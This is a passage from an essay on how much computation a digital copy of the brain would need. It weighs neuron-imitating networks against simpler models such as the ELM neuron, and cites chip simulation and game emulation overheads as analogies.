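Byrnes agrees that the brain's algorithms are expensive by everyday standards. One of his examples is a model of human vision that the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and colleagues tested on about 1,000 very short films of objects from 100 categories. Training took 512 processor nodes about 24 hours, and the human visual system is far larger than the model. Byrnes adds that nobody had yet refined such algorithms or built chips for them, and he regards their cost at industrial scale as an open question.

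About five years after the blog post, Dettmers wrote in a forum comment, under the username tim_dettmers, that his opinion had not changed and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be "physically impossible with classical computers". By AGI he meant a system that responds like a competent human and makes no silly mistakes. He allowed that quantum computers might change this, and he was much less pessimistic about systems that beat humans on average but still make stupid mistakes.

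In December 2025 he published *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, which argues mainly from the limits of hardware. He writes that moving data to where a chip needs it takes more resources as the distance grows, while arithmetic now takes few. He says that engineers could easily put $10^{19}$ FLOP/s on one chip, but that no memory could supply it with data fast enough. A hundred such chips would match his 2015 figure for the brain. If he is right about memory, counting FLOPs misses the main obstacle, so showing that the 2015 figure is too high does not answer his newer argument.

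### Costly activity and the energy budget

Another argument is meant to show that the brain uses its dendrites. Moore and colleagues reported in 2017 that dendrites in the cortex of freely moving rats produced spikes five to ten times as often as cell bodies. Spikes use energy, because the cell must pump charged atoms back across its membrane after each one. Dettmers argues that evolution most strongly optimises the functions that use the most energy, and that animals have about as many neurons as they can supply with energy. If so, it would be odd for an animal to use energy on dendritic spikes that did nothing.

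This is a good reason to think that dendritic spikes have some use. They might help determine when the neuron fires, or they might control which synapses grow stronger. But their frequency suggests that handling them takes only modest compute. If a neuron has 250 branches that each spike ten times a second, and a program uses 1,000 FLOPs per spike, the total is 2.5 million FLOP/s, about 7,000 times less than the imitating network needs. The program would also have to work out when each spike occurs, which could take more compute than handling the spikes, but nothing in the recordings suggests that it would take thousands of times more.

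The energy budget also limits how much computation the brain can do. According to Landauer's principle, a law of physics, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits per second. If it performed $10^{21}$ FLOPs per second, it could erase only about seven bits per FLOP, even with perfect efficiency. Ordinary digital circuits erase far more bits than that in a single operation on two long numbers.

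The brain almost certainly doesn't carry out $10^{21}$ FLOP/s the way a computer would. A digital copy might still need that many if the brain gets its results from physical processes that computers reproduce very inefficiently.

### Dependence on the medium

In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that the brain is in this situation. She calls a system practically medium independent if people could implement some formal description of it in a fundamentally different material, with resources they could realistically obtain, and if that description accounts for all the abilities researchers have observed in the system. A laptop qualifies, since engineers could in principle build a machine that did the same things from other components.

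Chirimuuta argues that the brain doesn't meet them, because evolution had to build it using few resources. Signalling takes the fewest resources when it uses properties the available material already has. Cells already contained molecules that bind to one another and reactions that spread from place to place, and nervous systems put these to use. She cites the neuroscientists Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin, who argue that most signalling in the brain consists of local chemical reactions that use little energy, and that spikes, which use much more, are reserved for fast messages over long distances.

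A digital computer uses almost none of its material's physical properties. It distinguishes only two ranges of voltage and uses extra energy, on cooling for example, to stop everything else from interfering. This makes programs easy to move between machines, but it wastes most of what the material could do. Chirimuuta argues that evolution would have selected against such waste, so the brain's abilities must depend on fine physical details, and anyone who tried to reproduce them in another material would need drastically more resources.

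She illustrates the waste with a human arm used as a signal. The arm carries one bit in a digital code, where it is either up or down. It carries much more information in an analogue code, because every angle that an observer can tell apart has its own meaning.

The example also shows why going digital may take few extra resources. If an observer can distinguish 256 angles, eight arms that each point up or down can send the same message. Needing eight times as many arms is a real increase, but it becomes drastic only if we insist on simulating the muscles and bones that move the original arm. Similarly, a dendrite adds two inputs by accumulating charge, but a computer can add two numbers without simulating any charge. The argument from the medium works only for details whose contribution has no description as short as "add two numbers".

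Chirimuuta thinks the brain has many details of this kind. She takes examples from the philosopher Rosa Cao, including the set of chemical sensors that each neuron carries and the role of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. She argues that artificial networks reproduce only some of the brain's abilities because they leave this chemistry out. Molecular simulations include it, but they take too much computation to scale up to a whole circuit. She concludes that human-like AGI on digital hardware is not feasible.

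She acknowledges that neuroscientists still disagree about how much detail a model can omit. She does not estimate how much energy a model would need if it included the chemistry, and suggests that others should. Without an estimate, "not feasible" could mean that the model would need more energy than present-day power supplies can provide, or more than the sun can, and she says the difference matters.

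Her conclusion is also limited to human-like AGI, by which she means a system that has the full set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, and gets them by approximating the brain's own algorithms. She allows that digital networks may develop an alien form of intelligence, or may already have one. Her argument therefore supports the premise that the brain's algorithms depend on the neuron's details, but gives little support to the premise that no other algorithm could do the same work with less computation.

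The imitation experiment also supports a much milder claim. A 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum took the experiment as a sign that people underrate animal brains when they compare them with artificial networks. Counting each neuron as one artificial unit underrates an animal's brain if its neurons typically do the useful work of several units. This requires only that the brain use a small part of the complexity the experiment measured, and it can be true even if there is an algorithm that needs less computation.

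## The case that simulating physical detail costs far more than the function

Byrnes's objections to Dettmers were about the arithmetic of one estimate, but he also has a more general reply to people who infer from the complexity of neurons that the brain's algorithms require a lot of computation. He argues that any physical part has many properties that play no role in its function, so a program that reproduces all of them does far more computation than one that only performs the function.

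### Transistors and pocket calculators

His simplest example is the transistor, an electrical switch. Describing a real transistor's behaviour takes three equations with 22 parameters, and Byrnes adds that this is only a first approximation. In a digital chip, though, the transistor's useful function is to be on or off. Chip designers arrange the circuit so that the rest of its behaviour doesn't affect the result.

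In *Thoughts on Hardware Compute Requirements for AGI*, Byrnes applies the same idea to a whole device. A laptop's processor can multiply two numbers directly, which might take a few clock cycles. The laptop could instead simulate a pocket calculator's chip, transistor by transistor, as the chip multiplies the same numbers. The simulation has to track how at least thousands of transistors, wires and capacitors affect one another over time, so it takes orders of magnitude longer to produce the same answer.

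Byrnes thinks that simulating neurons to get intelligence is like simulating a calculator to multiply two numbers. If researchers understood the brain's learning algorithms, they could write them directly for silicon chips, without simulating neurons. He cites a paper on pyramidal neurons in which dendritic spikes and synapses amount to a few logical ANDs and ORs, which check whether all or any of certain inputs are active. A computer could do that with much less than one FLOP per arriving spike. He strongly suspects that dendrites do other things too, and treats the paper only as a suggestive data point.

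The calculator and transistor examples apply to different estimates. Simulating a calculator's circuits is like running a compartmental model of a neuron, since both compute internal voltages that the answer doesn't require. A network trained to imitate inputs and outputs skips those voltages. One trained on a calculator's key presses and display would still have to multiply, and it might waste little computation.

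The transistor is a closer analogy for the imitating network, because its equations describe outward behaviour, such as how much current flows at a given voltage. Most of that behaviour is irrelevant in a digital chip. If most of a neuron's input-output mapping is also irrelevant to the brain, the neuron's function requires much less computation than the size of the imitating network suggests.

Whether a transistor's physical detail matters depends on the surrounding circuit. An audio amplifier relies on the transistor's smooth response to small changes in voltage, so a model that treated the transistor as an on-off switch would not reproduce the amplifier's output. Studying a transistor in isolation cannot show whether it is used as a switch or an amplifier.

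### One addition at four levels

A small example shows how quickly the cost grows with detail. Suppose a chip adds two 8-bit numbers, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255. A simple adder works as people do on paper, one column at a time. In each column, a one-bit adder takes the two digits $a$ and $b$ and the carry $c$ from the column to the right, and produces a digit of the sum and a new carry:

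$$\text{sum} = a \oplus b \oplus c \qquad\qquad \text{new carry} = (a \wedge b) \vee (c \wedge (a \oplus b))$$

Here $\oplus$ gives 1 when its two inputs differ, $\wedge$ gives 1 when both are 1, and $\vee$ gives 1 when at least one is 1. Engineers build these operations from logic gates, small circuits that each perform one of them or a similar operation, and build the gates from transistors. Jonas and Kording (2017) describe the same layers in a real processor in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*

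The counts below use assumptions chosen only for illustration. Each one-bit adder has five gates, two with eight transistors each and three with four each. That makes 28 transistors per bit and 224 for the whole eight-bit adder.

A circuit simulation follows the voltages and currents through time. If it takes 1,000 time steps, and each transistor needs 100 FLOPs per step, the addition takes

$$8 \times 28 \times 1{,}000 \times 100 = 22.4 \text{ million FLOPs}$$

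A switch-level simulation treats every transistor as fully on or fully off. The program updates all the transistors repeatedly until no wire changes. Suppose it makes ten passes and performs five simple operations on each transistor per pass. A gate-level simulation leaves out the transistors and evaluates each gate once, starting from the rightmost column. A program that only needs to compute the sum uses the computer's built-in add instruction.

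| Level | What the program tracks | Illustrative count | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Voltages and currents over time | 224 transistors × 1,000 steps × 100 | 22,400,000 |
| Switch | Which transistors are on | 224 transistors × 10 passes × 5 | 11,200 |
| Gate | The output of each gate | 40 gates × 1 | 40 |
| Function | The two numbers and their sum | 1 instruction | 1 |

The comparison mixes FLOPs with logic operations, and a FLOP takes more hardware. The assumptions could also be far off. But even with a tenth of the time steps and a tenth of the FLOPs per step, the circuit simulation would take 224,000 FLOPs, which is still a lot for one sum.

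The largest single saving in the table, a factor of 2,000, comes from no longer tracking voltages through time. At the gate level, most of the waste is gone, and the remaining factor of 40 can also be eliminated. A 64-bit processor applies a logic operation to 64 pairs of bits at once, so a program could simulate 64 separate adders, each with its own two numbers, in the same 40 operations. Ignoring the work of arranging the bits, that is fewer than the 64 instructions needed to add the pairs one by one. A simulation of the right parts at the right level can therefore take about as little computation as the function itself.

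### Carlsmith's test on a known chip

Carlsmith's report for the funder Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, contains a similar calculation for a modern chip. One of his ways of estimating the brain's computing power, which he calls the mechanistic method, is to count its parts, such as neurons and synapses, and budget some FLOPs for the activity of each. He asks what estimate this method would give for a computer that we didn't understand.

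His example is the V100, an Nvidia graphics processor with about $2 \times 10^{10}$ transistors and a clock that ticks about $10^9$ times per second. At one FLOP per transistor per tick, matching the chip would take $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. A V100 that simulated itself at one FLOP per transistor per tick would need more than two days to simulate one second of its own activity.

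The excess arises because the chip has 200,000 transistor-ticks for every FLOP it performs, including the ticks of transistors that are idle or holding data. A simulation that uses one FLOP per transistor per tick therefore needs 200,000 transistor-ticks of real hardware to reproduce a single transistor-tick.

Carlsmith concludes that budgets based on synapses and spikes "could easily be overkill" for the tasks the brain performs, but he doesn't know by how much. Without knowing how a V100 processes information, he sees no way to adjust the method so that it gives $10^{14}$ instead of $2 \times 10^{19}$. An estimate could also be too low if it counted parts at a level too coarse to reproduce the brain's performance. Parts of a computer don't correspond neatly to parts of a brain, and the brain has components smaller than neurons, such as ion channels and proteins.

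Carlsmith does give reasons to expect that the brain's functions need less computation than a simulation of its physical detail. Evolution had to build the brain from slow, unreliable cells, fit it into a small volume, run it on little energy and encode its design in a genome, without ever starting again from scratch. Engineers face these limits much less. If the limits explain a lot of the brain's organisation, much of what the brain does may be comparatively easy for a computer. Carlsmith also lists many ways his estimate might be too low, but on balance he finds the reasons for smaller compute budgets more compelling.

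### A processor simulated switch by switch

A group called Visual6502 has done something close to Byrnes's calculator simulation with a real chip, the 6507. This chip ran Atari's early game console and is nearly identical to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I. The group removed the casing from a 6507, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how all its 3,510 transistors connect. They wrote a simulator that reproduces the state of every transistor and wire well enough to run the original games.

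Even after Michael Steil and others rewrote the simulation in C, a language that produces fast programs, it ran at only about 1,000 clock ticks per second, according to NESdev Wiki's *6502*, compared with a million for the real chip. This version took about ten seconds to show the opening banner of the Commodore 64 home computer, even with the machine's memory test left out.

Carlsmith assumes that the computer running the simulation ticked about a billion times per second, so the simulation used about a million of the computer's ticks for each tick of the 6502, or nearly 300 per transistor. The wiki's comparison would put the overhead much higher, at two billion, because it describes the computer as perhaps two million times faster than the original chip, and the simulation still ran a thousand times slower than that chip. Modern processors do more per tick than old ones, so comparing clock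 speeds probably understates the overhead, but the wiki's estimate, which it qualifies with "perhaps", is also weak evidence.

Simulating the chip's physics would take even more computation than the figure of a million suggests, because all these early simulators work at the switch level, according to NESdev Wiki. A contributor to the forum thread *Transistor level emulation* confirms that Visual6502's program leaves out analogue behaviour, unlike SPICE, a standard program for calculating voltages and currents in a circuit. Nobody in these sources reports simulating the whole 6502 in that much detail.

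The factor has also shrunk without any loss of detail. In *perfect6502*, Steil gave the speed of a highly optimised version as 1/150 that of a real 6502 on a high-end 2014 processor. A newer description of *perfect6502* gives 1/30 on a high-end 2020 processor. If both processors ran at four billion ticks per second, which is only a guess, the simulation needed about 600,000 ticks for each tick of the 6502 on the 2014 processor and about 120,000 on the 2020 one. A measured simulation cost is therefore only an upper limit, which better hardware and more careful programming can lower.

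Jonas and Kording used the simulated chip to test the methods of neuroscience. They recorded its activity as it started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The simulator generated about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second and was too slow for anyone to play the games for a reasonable time.

In one experiment, they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors, about 45 per cent of the total, made no difference to any of the games. Another 1,560 were necessary for all three, and the remaining 385 for only one or two. A faithful simulation therefore uses much of its computation on transistors whose individual loss would not stop any of these games from starting. Deleting all 1,565 together might still cause a failure, since some may stand in for one another, and others may matter later in a game or in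 different software.

Jonas and Kording's main result is less encouraging for anyone hoping to replace a brain with something that needs less computation. They had a complete wiring diagram of the processor and could record from every transistor at once, but the standard methods of neuroscience didn't show them how it handles information. They already knew how it does that from computer engineering. Someone with only the recordings might be able to simulate the chip but not to write the short program that does the same job.

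Byrnes thinks people would close this gap fairly quickly for intelligence. If the first human-level AI were an unnecessarily detailed brain simulation, he guesses that within three years of the algorithm becoming widely known, somebody would work out which part produces the intelligence and write a version without the rest. Engineers could remove a part of a working AI and see directly whether it still performed its tasks, which the neuroscientists' recordings don't allow. But Jonas and Kording could also do this with their chip, and finding out which transistors were necessary didn't help them much to understand what those transistors did.

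### Old games on new computers

Emulators are programs that let one computer run software written for another. They are a useful test because people have built several for the same machine at different levels of accuracy, and players can judge whether the result is still the same game.

In December 2025, Byrnes added an example from a 2011 Ars Technica article to *Thoughts on Hardware Compute Requirements for AGI*. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console, generally ran at a clock speed of about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful emulator struggled to make it keep up with the console on a 3-gigahertz computer, which has a clock a thousand times as fast. But in the 1990s, rougher emulators had run well on 25-megahertz computers, at only about eight times the console's clock speed. They generally needed special fixes for particular games, and their pictures didn't always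 match the console's exactly.

The faithful emulator thus needed a clock about 120 times as fast as the rough ones did. This ratio is only a rough measure of how much extra computation accuracy requires. A 2011 processor does more work per tick than one from the 1990s, so the true difference in computation was probably larger, but some of it may have had nothing to do with accuracy. bsnes, the best-known faithful emulator, puts accuracy and clean code above everything else and never uses shortcuts for speed, according to its documentation page, *Nintendo - SNES / Famicom (bsnes Accuracy)*. It comes in accuracy, balanced and performance versions, which differ slightly in how they emulate the graphics chip, so users can choose how much accuracy to give up for speed.

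None of these emulators simulates transistors. Even the faithful one reproduces only what each of the console's chips does and when. *Emulation accuracy* (2017), an article by the developers of mGBA, another emulator, attributes part of the slowness of bsnes (by then renamed higan) to its timing, which is accurate to the clock tick and requires the program to keep switching between the parts of the console it emulates.

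The article also shows that players disagreed about what an emulator needed to do. Many were happy with ZSNES, which mGBA describes as "wildly inaccurate", because most popular games ran well on it, though a few games failed badly. For speedrunners, who compete to finish a game as fast as possible, any inaccuracy was a problem. The function they need takes more computation to reproduce, even though the console and the games are the same.

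Byrnes's most extreme example, from the same Ars Technica article, is DICE, an emulator for very old arcade games. The fastest computers available in 2011 could not run *Pong*, the 1972 table-tennis game, at full speed in DICE. He writes that DICE simulates every transistor, but other descriptions suggest a coarser level. Recalbox, a system for playing old games, describes it as working "logic gate by logic gate", down to the analogue video signal. Emulation General Wiki's *Discrete circuitry-based arcade games* describes it as simulating each logic chip on the board individually. The project's page, SourceForge's *DICE*, mentions only "discrete logic components" and machines without a processor.

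DICE therefore probably belongs near the gate level of the addition example, where simulation seemed to take little computation. *Pong* still took a lot of computation to simulate because of how the machine works. It had no processor and no program. According to e-basteln, the website of a hobbyist who restored an original circuit board, sixty-some simple chips produced the whole game through their wiring. Those chips drew the television picture point by point, so their signals changed millions of times per second even when nothing happened in the game. A program that only plays *Pong* has to update a ball, two bats and a score perhaps sixty times per second, and then draw them.

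The 2011 speed is also out of date, since Recalbox now presents DICE as the way to play these games faithfully. Simulating a whole console at the transistor level is still much harder. 8bitnews' *Transistor Level NES Simulation* describes MetalNES, which simulates the Super Nintendo's predecessor this way, as far too slow to play anything on.

### How large the gap is for a neuron

These cases leave little doubt that copying a system's physical detail can take vastly more computation than performing its function. The ratio ranges from about eight for a rough Super Nintendo emulator to a million for an early 6502 simulation, mostly because the programs reproduce different amounts of detail. We can't work out the ratio for a neuron from this range.

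We don't know which part of a computer a neuron resembles. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains, and point out that a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. It might be more like an adder, or a small processor with its own memory. A function can also take a lot of computation even when simulating the physical detail takes far more. On Carlsmith's crude count, simulating a V100 takes 200,000 times as much computation as the V100 performs, but the V100 still performs $10^{14}$ FLOP/s. If a neuron's function took a ten-thousandth of the computation of the network that imitates it, it would need about two million FLOP/s, which is more than a single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model takes. All of these comparisons also come from machines that people designed to have simple functions, and neurons may not be like that.

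Chess gives some evidence about brains. Christiano remarked in 2018 that a program can play chess much better than any human with "a brain very much smaller than an insect brain". Byrnes roughly estimates that a network like the one in AlphaZero, which taught itself to play at a superhuman level, has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. Parameters are not the same as computation, because such a program runs its network many times for each move. Still, people once thought that chess used all of a player's intelligence, and it turned out to need only a very small network. Christiano expects that science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, though he says it isn't clear how much better.

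Byrnes suggests that writing the brain's learning algorithms sensibly, instead of simulating the neurons that run them, would reduce the computation needed by "maybe a factor of 100". He adds in the same sentence that he is stating this without justification. The examples in this debate make 100 look modest, but they don't justify his estimate for neurons.

The factor of 100 also matters less to Byrnes's position than it seems to, because he keeps it as a safety margin and leaves it out of his final figure. He starts from Carlsmith's budget of 1 to 100 FLOPs for each spike that arrives at a synapse, rather than from a compartmental model or an imitating network, and chooses the lowest value, 1. The model neuron that Beniaguev and colleagues copied received up to 16,000 spikes per second, so this rule would give it at most 16,000 FLOP/s. The imitating network takes about $2 \times 10^{10}$,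 over a million times as much. So nearly all of his disagreement with someone who takes the imitating network's figure as the computation a neuron requires comes from the choice of one FLOP per spike. That choice is only reasonable if most of what dendrites do to those spikes is either simple or unimportant to the brain.

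## Whether the size of an imitating network measures the difficulty of the function

The size of the imitating network is only an upper bound on the size needed to copy the neuron. Smaller networks did worse, but they were of the same kind and trained in the same way, so they are weak evidence about other designs. If copying the neuron did take a network of that size, the amount of computation it uses would be a better guide than Byrnes's one FLOP per spike.

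Most obviously, the temporal convolutional network lacks a running memory, so at every step it has to recompute the effect of past input from a stored record.

### The cost of having no running memory

Suppose each arriving spike raises a voltage, and the effect fades exponentially with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. After 20 milliseconds, 37 per cent of the effect remains. It takes $20 \ln 100 \approx 92$ milliseconds to fall to 1 per cent. A network without a running state that follows the effect that far, in steps of one millisecond, has to compute

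$$v(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{91} e^{-k/20}\,x(t-k)$$

where $x(t-k)$ is the input $k$ milliseconds ago. That takes 92 stored inputs, 92 weights and 92 multiplications at every step. A program that keeps the voltage as a running variable computes

$$v(t) = e^{-1/20}\,v(t-1) + x(t)$$

This takes one multiplication and one addition, and it includes the small remaining effect of input older than 92 milliseconds. The difference grows with the length of the memory. The NMDA current in the model neuron fades with a time constant of 70 milliseconds, so following it down to 1 per cent would take 322 stored steps, while a running variable would still need only one multiplication and one addition.

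The 92 weights are all powers of a single number, about 0.951. Measuring complexity by the number of weights would therefore give 92 for a rule with one adjustable constant. Similarly, Beniaguev and colleagues used a single unit with 8,000 weights to copy an integrate-and-fire neuron whose own rule needs only 100 synaptic weights, a leak rate, a threshold and a reset.

Extra layers also lengthen the memory of a convolutional network, because each layer takes its input from a span of time in the previous layer's output. Some of the seven layers may therefore be needed only to cover earlier inputs. Removing the NMDA receptors doesn't show whether this is so, because it eliminates both a nonlinear interaction and the slowest synaptic current.

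### Smaller copies of the same neuron

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, built a model around running variables and trained it on the simulated data that Beniaguev and colleagues had released. Their Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron goes through four steps in each millisecond:

1. It updates a trace for every synapse. The trace jumps when a spike arrives and fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds.
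2. It feeds the traces and the current contents of its memory into a small network with one hidden layer, which proposes a change to each memory unit.
3. It lets each memory unit fade a little and adds the proposed change.
4. It predicts the voltage and the chance of a spike from weighted sums of the memory units.

The rule for a memory unit $m$ is

$$m(t) = \kappa\, m(t-1) + \lambda(1-\kappa)\,\Delta m(t), \qquad \kappa = e^{-1/\tau}$$

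Here $\tau$ is the unit's learned time constant in milliseconds, $\Delta m$ is the proposed change, and $\lambda$ is a fixed scaling factor. This is the running variable from the 20-millisecond example, except that the new contribution comes from a nonlinear network.

A second version also uses the shape of the dendrites. It adds up the traces of neighbouring synapses on each branch and passes only those sums to the small network. The table compares these models with the original network and two others. Spieler and colleagues counted a model as a good copy if it reached a spike-prediction score (AUC) of 0.991, roughly what the original network achieved.

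| Model | Adjustable parameters | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, 7 layers | 9.2 million | 0.9911 |
| LSTM, a general-purpose network with a running state | 266,000 | about 0.991 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | about 0.991 |
| ELM neuron with branches | 8,104 | above 0.991 |
| ELM neuron with branches, smallest version | 5,329 | 0.9915 |
| Integrate-and-fire neuron | 1,280 | 0.9117 |

The smallest branched version has about 1,700 times fewer parameters than the convolutional network and is slightly more accurate. Its voltage error is also lower, at 0.66 millivolts compared with 0.71.

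Engineers did not design the LSTM to resemble a neuron, yet it has 35 times fewer parameters than the original network, so much of that network's size came from its lack of a running state. The reduction from 53,000 to 8,104 parameters uses knowledge of the neuron's anatomy. In the training data, inputs next to each other on the list usually sit next to each other on a branch, and the model became less accurate when Spieler and colleagues ignored that order.

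The neuron was still not simple. An accurate copy needed 10 to 20 memory units, while an integrate-and-fire neuron has one variable. Removing the hidden layer made the predictions much worse. The integrate-and-fire neuron ranked about 88 of every 1,000 silent milliseconds above an average spike, compared with about 9 for the accurate copies. The fitting may explain part of that failure, since the fitted neuron seems to have stayed below its firing threshold. But an ELM neuron with a single memory unit and no nonlinear integration did only a little better, at about 75.

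### FLOPs for the smallest accurate copy

The smallest version has 45 branches with 65 synapses each, 15 memory units and, by the authors' usual rule, 30 hidden units. From these numbers we can estimate its cost per millisecond, counting two FLOPs for each multiply-accumulate and ten for each smooth nonlinear function:

| Step | Calculation | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Update the synaptic traces and add them up by branch | 2,925 synapses × 4 | 11,700 |
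| Compute the hidden units | (45 + 15) × 30 × 2 | 3,600 |
| Compute the proposed changes | 30 × 15 × 2 | 900 |
| Nonlinear functions, memory updates and outputs | | about 300 |
| Total | | about 16,500 |

That is about 16.5 million FLOP/s, or 1,100 times less than the convolutional network.

Most of this computation is avoidable. All the synaptic traces fade at the same rate, so a program can keep one trace per branch and add a synapse's weight to it only when a spike arrives. The model neuron received at most 16 spikes per millisecond, and each spike reaches two or three of the copy's synapses. Fewer than 100 FLOPs can therefore replace the 11,700 in the first row. The total falls to about 4,900 FLOPs per millisecond, or roughly 5 million FLOP/s. That is about what four Hodgkin-Huxley compartments would take, and nearly 4,000 times less than the convolutional network takes.

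The best copy takes about 300 times as many FLOPs as Byrnes's rule gives for this neuron, compared with over a million times as many for the original network. So even someone who thinks the brain needs the neuron's whole input-output mapping has no reason, on this evidence, to assume that computing it takes $2 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP/s. The figure of 5 million FLOP/s is also an upper limit, which a better design could lower further.

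A copy may not become complete at any particular size. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, fitted ELM neurons of many sizes to the same simulated voltages. After they subtracted the error that no model size removed, the remaining error fell as a power law of the number of parameters, across a hundredfold range of sizes. If the exponent were one half, halving that error would always take four times as many parameters. The size of a good copy therefore depends on where researchers set the standard, and the standard of 0.991 came from the performance of one convolutional network.

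### Models with two layers or fewer

Some researchers describe the dendrites with even simpler models. In a two-layer model, each dendritic subunit adds up its own inputs and passes the sum through a nonlinear function $s$. The soma adds up the results and applies another nonlinear function $g$:

$$y = g\left(\sum_{j} a_j\, s\left(\sum_{i \in j} w_i x_i\right)\right)$$

The inner sum covers the synapses $i$ on subunit $j$, and $a_j$ is how strongly that subunit affects the soma. Carlsmith lists a 2003 study in which Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues fitted such a model to a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron, using highly varied patterns of input. The model explained 94 per cent of the variance in the response, while a one-layer model explained 82 per cent.

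Even one layer can imitate a neuron well when the input resembles that in a living brain. In *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*, Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018) used a compartmental model of a layer 2/3 pyramidal neuron from the mouse visual cortex. They adjusted its input until the voltage in its dendrites resembled recordings other researchers had made in living mice. They then removed the model neuron's ability to fire and tried to predict the voltage at its soma.

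A single subunit, which summed all the filtered inputs and applied at most one nonlinear function, explained about 90 per cent of the variance, while a model with 23 subunits in six layers explained 91.5 per cent. By a similar count to the one above, the single subunit takes about 60,000 FLOP/s and the larger model perhaps ten times that. When the researchers varied the rate, synchrony and clustering of the inputs, extra layers never improved the prediction by more than about two percentage points.

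Their explanation is that NMDA receptors and other active channels mostly changed the linear part of the neuron's response under these conditions. These channels made the effect of each excitatory input larger and longer, and a weighted sum can represent this with different weights and time constants. Splitting each input into a fast and a slow channel improved the predictions more than going from one subunit to 23. The ELM neuron also needed many running variables. In both cases, memory over several timescales accounts for a good part of what simple point neurons miss.

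The same study shows why clean laboratory experiments can mislead. Versions of the neuron that differed in the strength of their NMDA receptors behaved very differently when neighbouring synapses received a short, regular sequence of inputs, but with realistic input their voltages were almost the same apart from a constant shift. When two versions differed instead in how their NMDA receptors lose sensitivity under repeated use, they responded alike to the short sequence but very differently to realistic input.

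These results don't contradict the finding that NMDA receptors make a layer 5 neuron harder to copy, because the cell type, the input and the predicted quantity all differ. Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted voltage, mostly in the range the neuron usually occupies. The extra subunits helped mainly with the largest rises in voltage, which are the most likely to produce a spike. A model can therefore explain 90 per cent of the variance in voltage and still predict spike times poorly.

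### Why a branching tree limits the cost

Carlsmith credits Dario Amodei, a technical adviser on his report, with a general reason to expect dendrites to add little computation. Many forms of dendritic computation apply a nonlinear function to the sum of some of the neuron's inputs. Each input enters the tree at one place, and the branches only merge on the way to the soma, so there can't be more useful nonlinear steps than inputs.

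In his example, adding one input takes 1 FLOP and a nonlinear function takes 10. A point neuron with 1,000 inputs then takes

$$1{,}000 + 10 = 1{,}010 \text{ FLOPs}$$

If the neuron has ten subunits with 100 inputs each, the total is

$$10 \times (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1{,}120 \text{ FLOPs}$$

The subunits add only 11 per cent to the computation, because each input enters only one sum. Even with a separate subunit for every input, they would add at most about eleven times the point neuron's FLOPs. If each of the ten subunits received all 1,000 inputs, the total would be 10,120 FLOPs. The convolutional network's first layer is connected this way, with weights for every synapse in each of its 128 units. The branched ELM neuron uses a tree, which is one reason it is so much smaller.

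The argument assumes that the program uses a FLOP for every input at every time step, a weakness Carlsmith himself points out. His own budget counts FLOPs only when a spike arrives, so the subunits can account for most of the total. With 1,000 inputs that each fire once per second, one spike arrives per millisecond on average. A point neuron then takes about 11 FLOPs per millisecond, 1 for the spike and 10 for the nonlinear function. If the program also updates 100 subunits every millisecond, at 11 FLOPs each, the total is about 1,111, or about a hundred times as much.

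The estimate for the ELM neuron shows the same effect. Processing synapses only when spikes arrive takes fewer than 100 of the 4,900 FLOPs per millisecond, and running the small network a thousand times per second takes nearly all the rest. Carlsmith thinks it may be possible to update the subunits less often, which would reduce this computation. Using fewer subunits would also reduce it. Stephen Baccus, one of the neuroscientists he consulted, recalled estimates from Bartlett Mel that about five would be enough.

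Various experts were sympathetic to the tree argument, but Shaul Druckmann was sceptical of arguments based on how little computation a small multilayer model of the dendrites needs. He also didn't think it was obvious that standard compartmental models capture everything a neuron does.

Signals that travel back from the soma also complicate the argument. Eberhardt, Herz and Häusler (2019), in *Tuft dendrites of pyramidal neurons operate as feedback-modulated functional subunits*, studied the upper branches of a simulated pyramidal neuron from CA1, part of the hippocampus. A two-layer model in which signals travel only towards the soma could not describe the neuron's response to brief inputs to these branches. For most of the branches, it was enough to add a feedback signal from each subunit's output to its input. This adds little computation, since the program only needs to add one more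 number per subunit at each step.

### What the small models miss

An average score can hide a failure at the moments that matter most. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, for example, also simulated a CA1 neuron, giving it the kind of input it would receive while an animal ran round a circular track. A model with two layers of simple subunits explained 96 per cent of the variance in the voltage at the soma, about as much as a deep network did.

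Both the small models and the deep network had trouble with spikelets, the small bumps that sodium spikes in the dendrites produce at the soma. Spikelets contribute little to the overall variance but strongly influence when the neuron fires. When the researchers blocked the sodium channels in the dendrites, the remaining voltage predicted the timing of the neuron's spikes noticeably less well.

They then tried to predict the sodium channels' contribution separately. Even the better models explained less than 70 per cent of its variance. Giving each subunit its own internal dynamics helped most, more than doubling the share explained. Without these dynamics, a subunit's output stays high for as long as its input does, whereas a dendritic spike ends quickly. A densely connected deep network of units without internal dynamics did not solve the problem. So a larger network doesn't always succeed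 where a small one fails, and here the models again needed a running state.

The study also gives reason to doubt that AUC is a good test of a copy. Scores based on the same curve could not distinguish predictions made with the dendritic spikes from those made without them, because the many milliseconds without a spike dominate the result. The ELM neuron matched the original network on AUC and voltage error, but those two scores aren't enough to establish that it reproduces spike timing equally well. Spieler and colleagues found that differences between their models were easier to see in the share of spikes each model detected at a low false-alarm rate.

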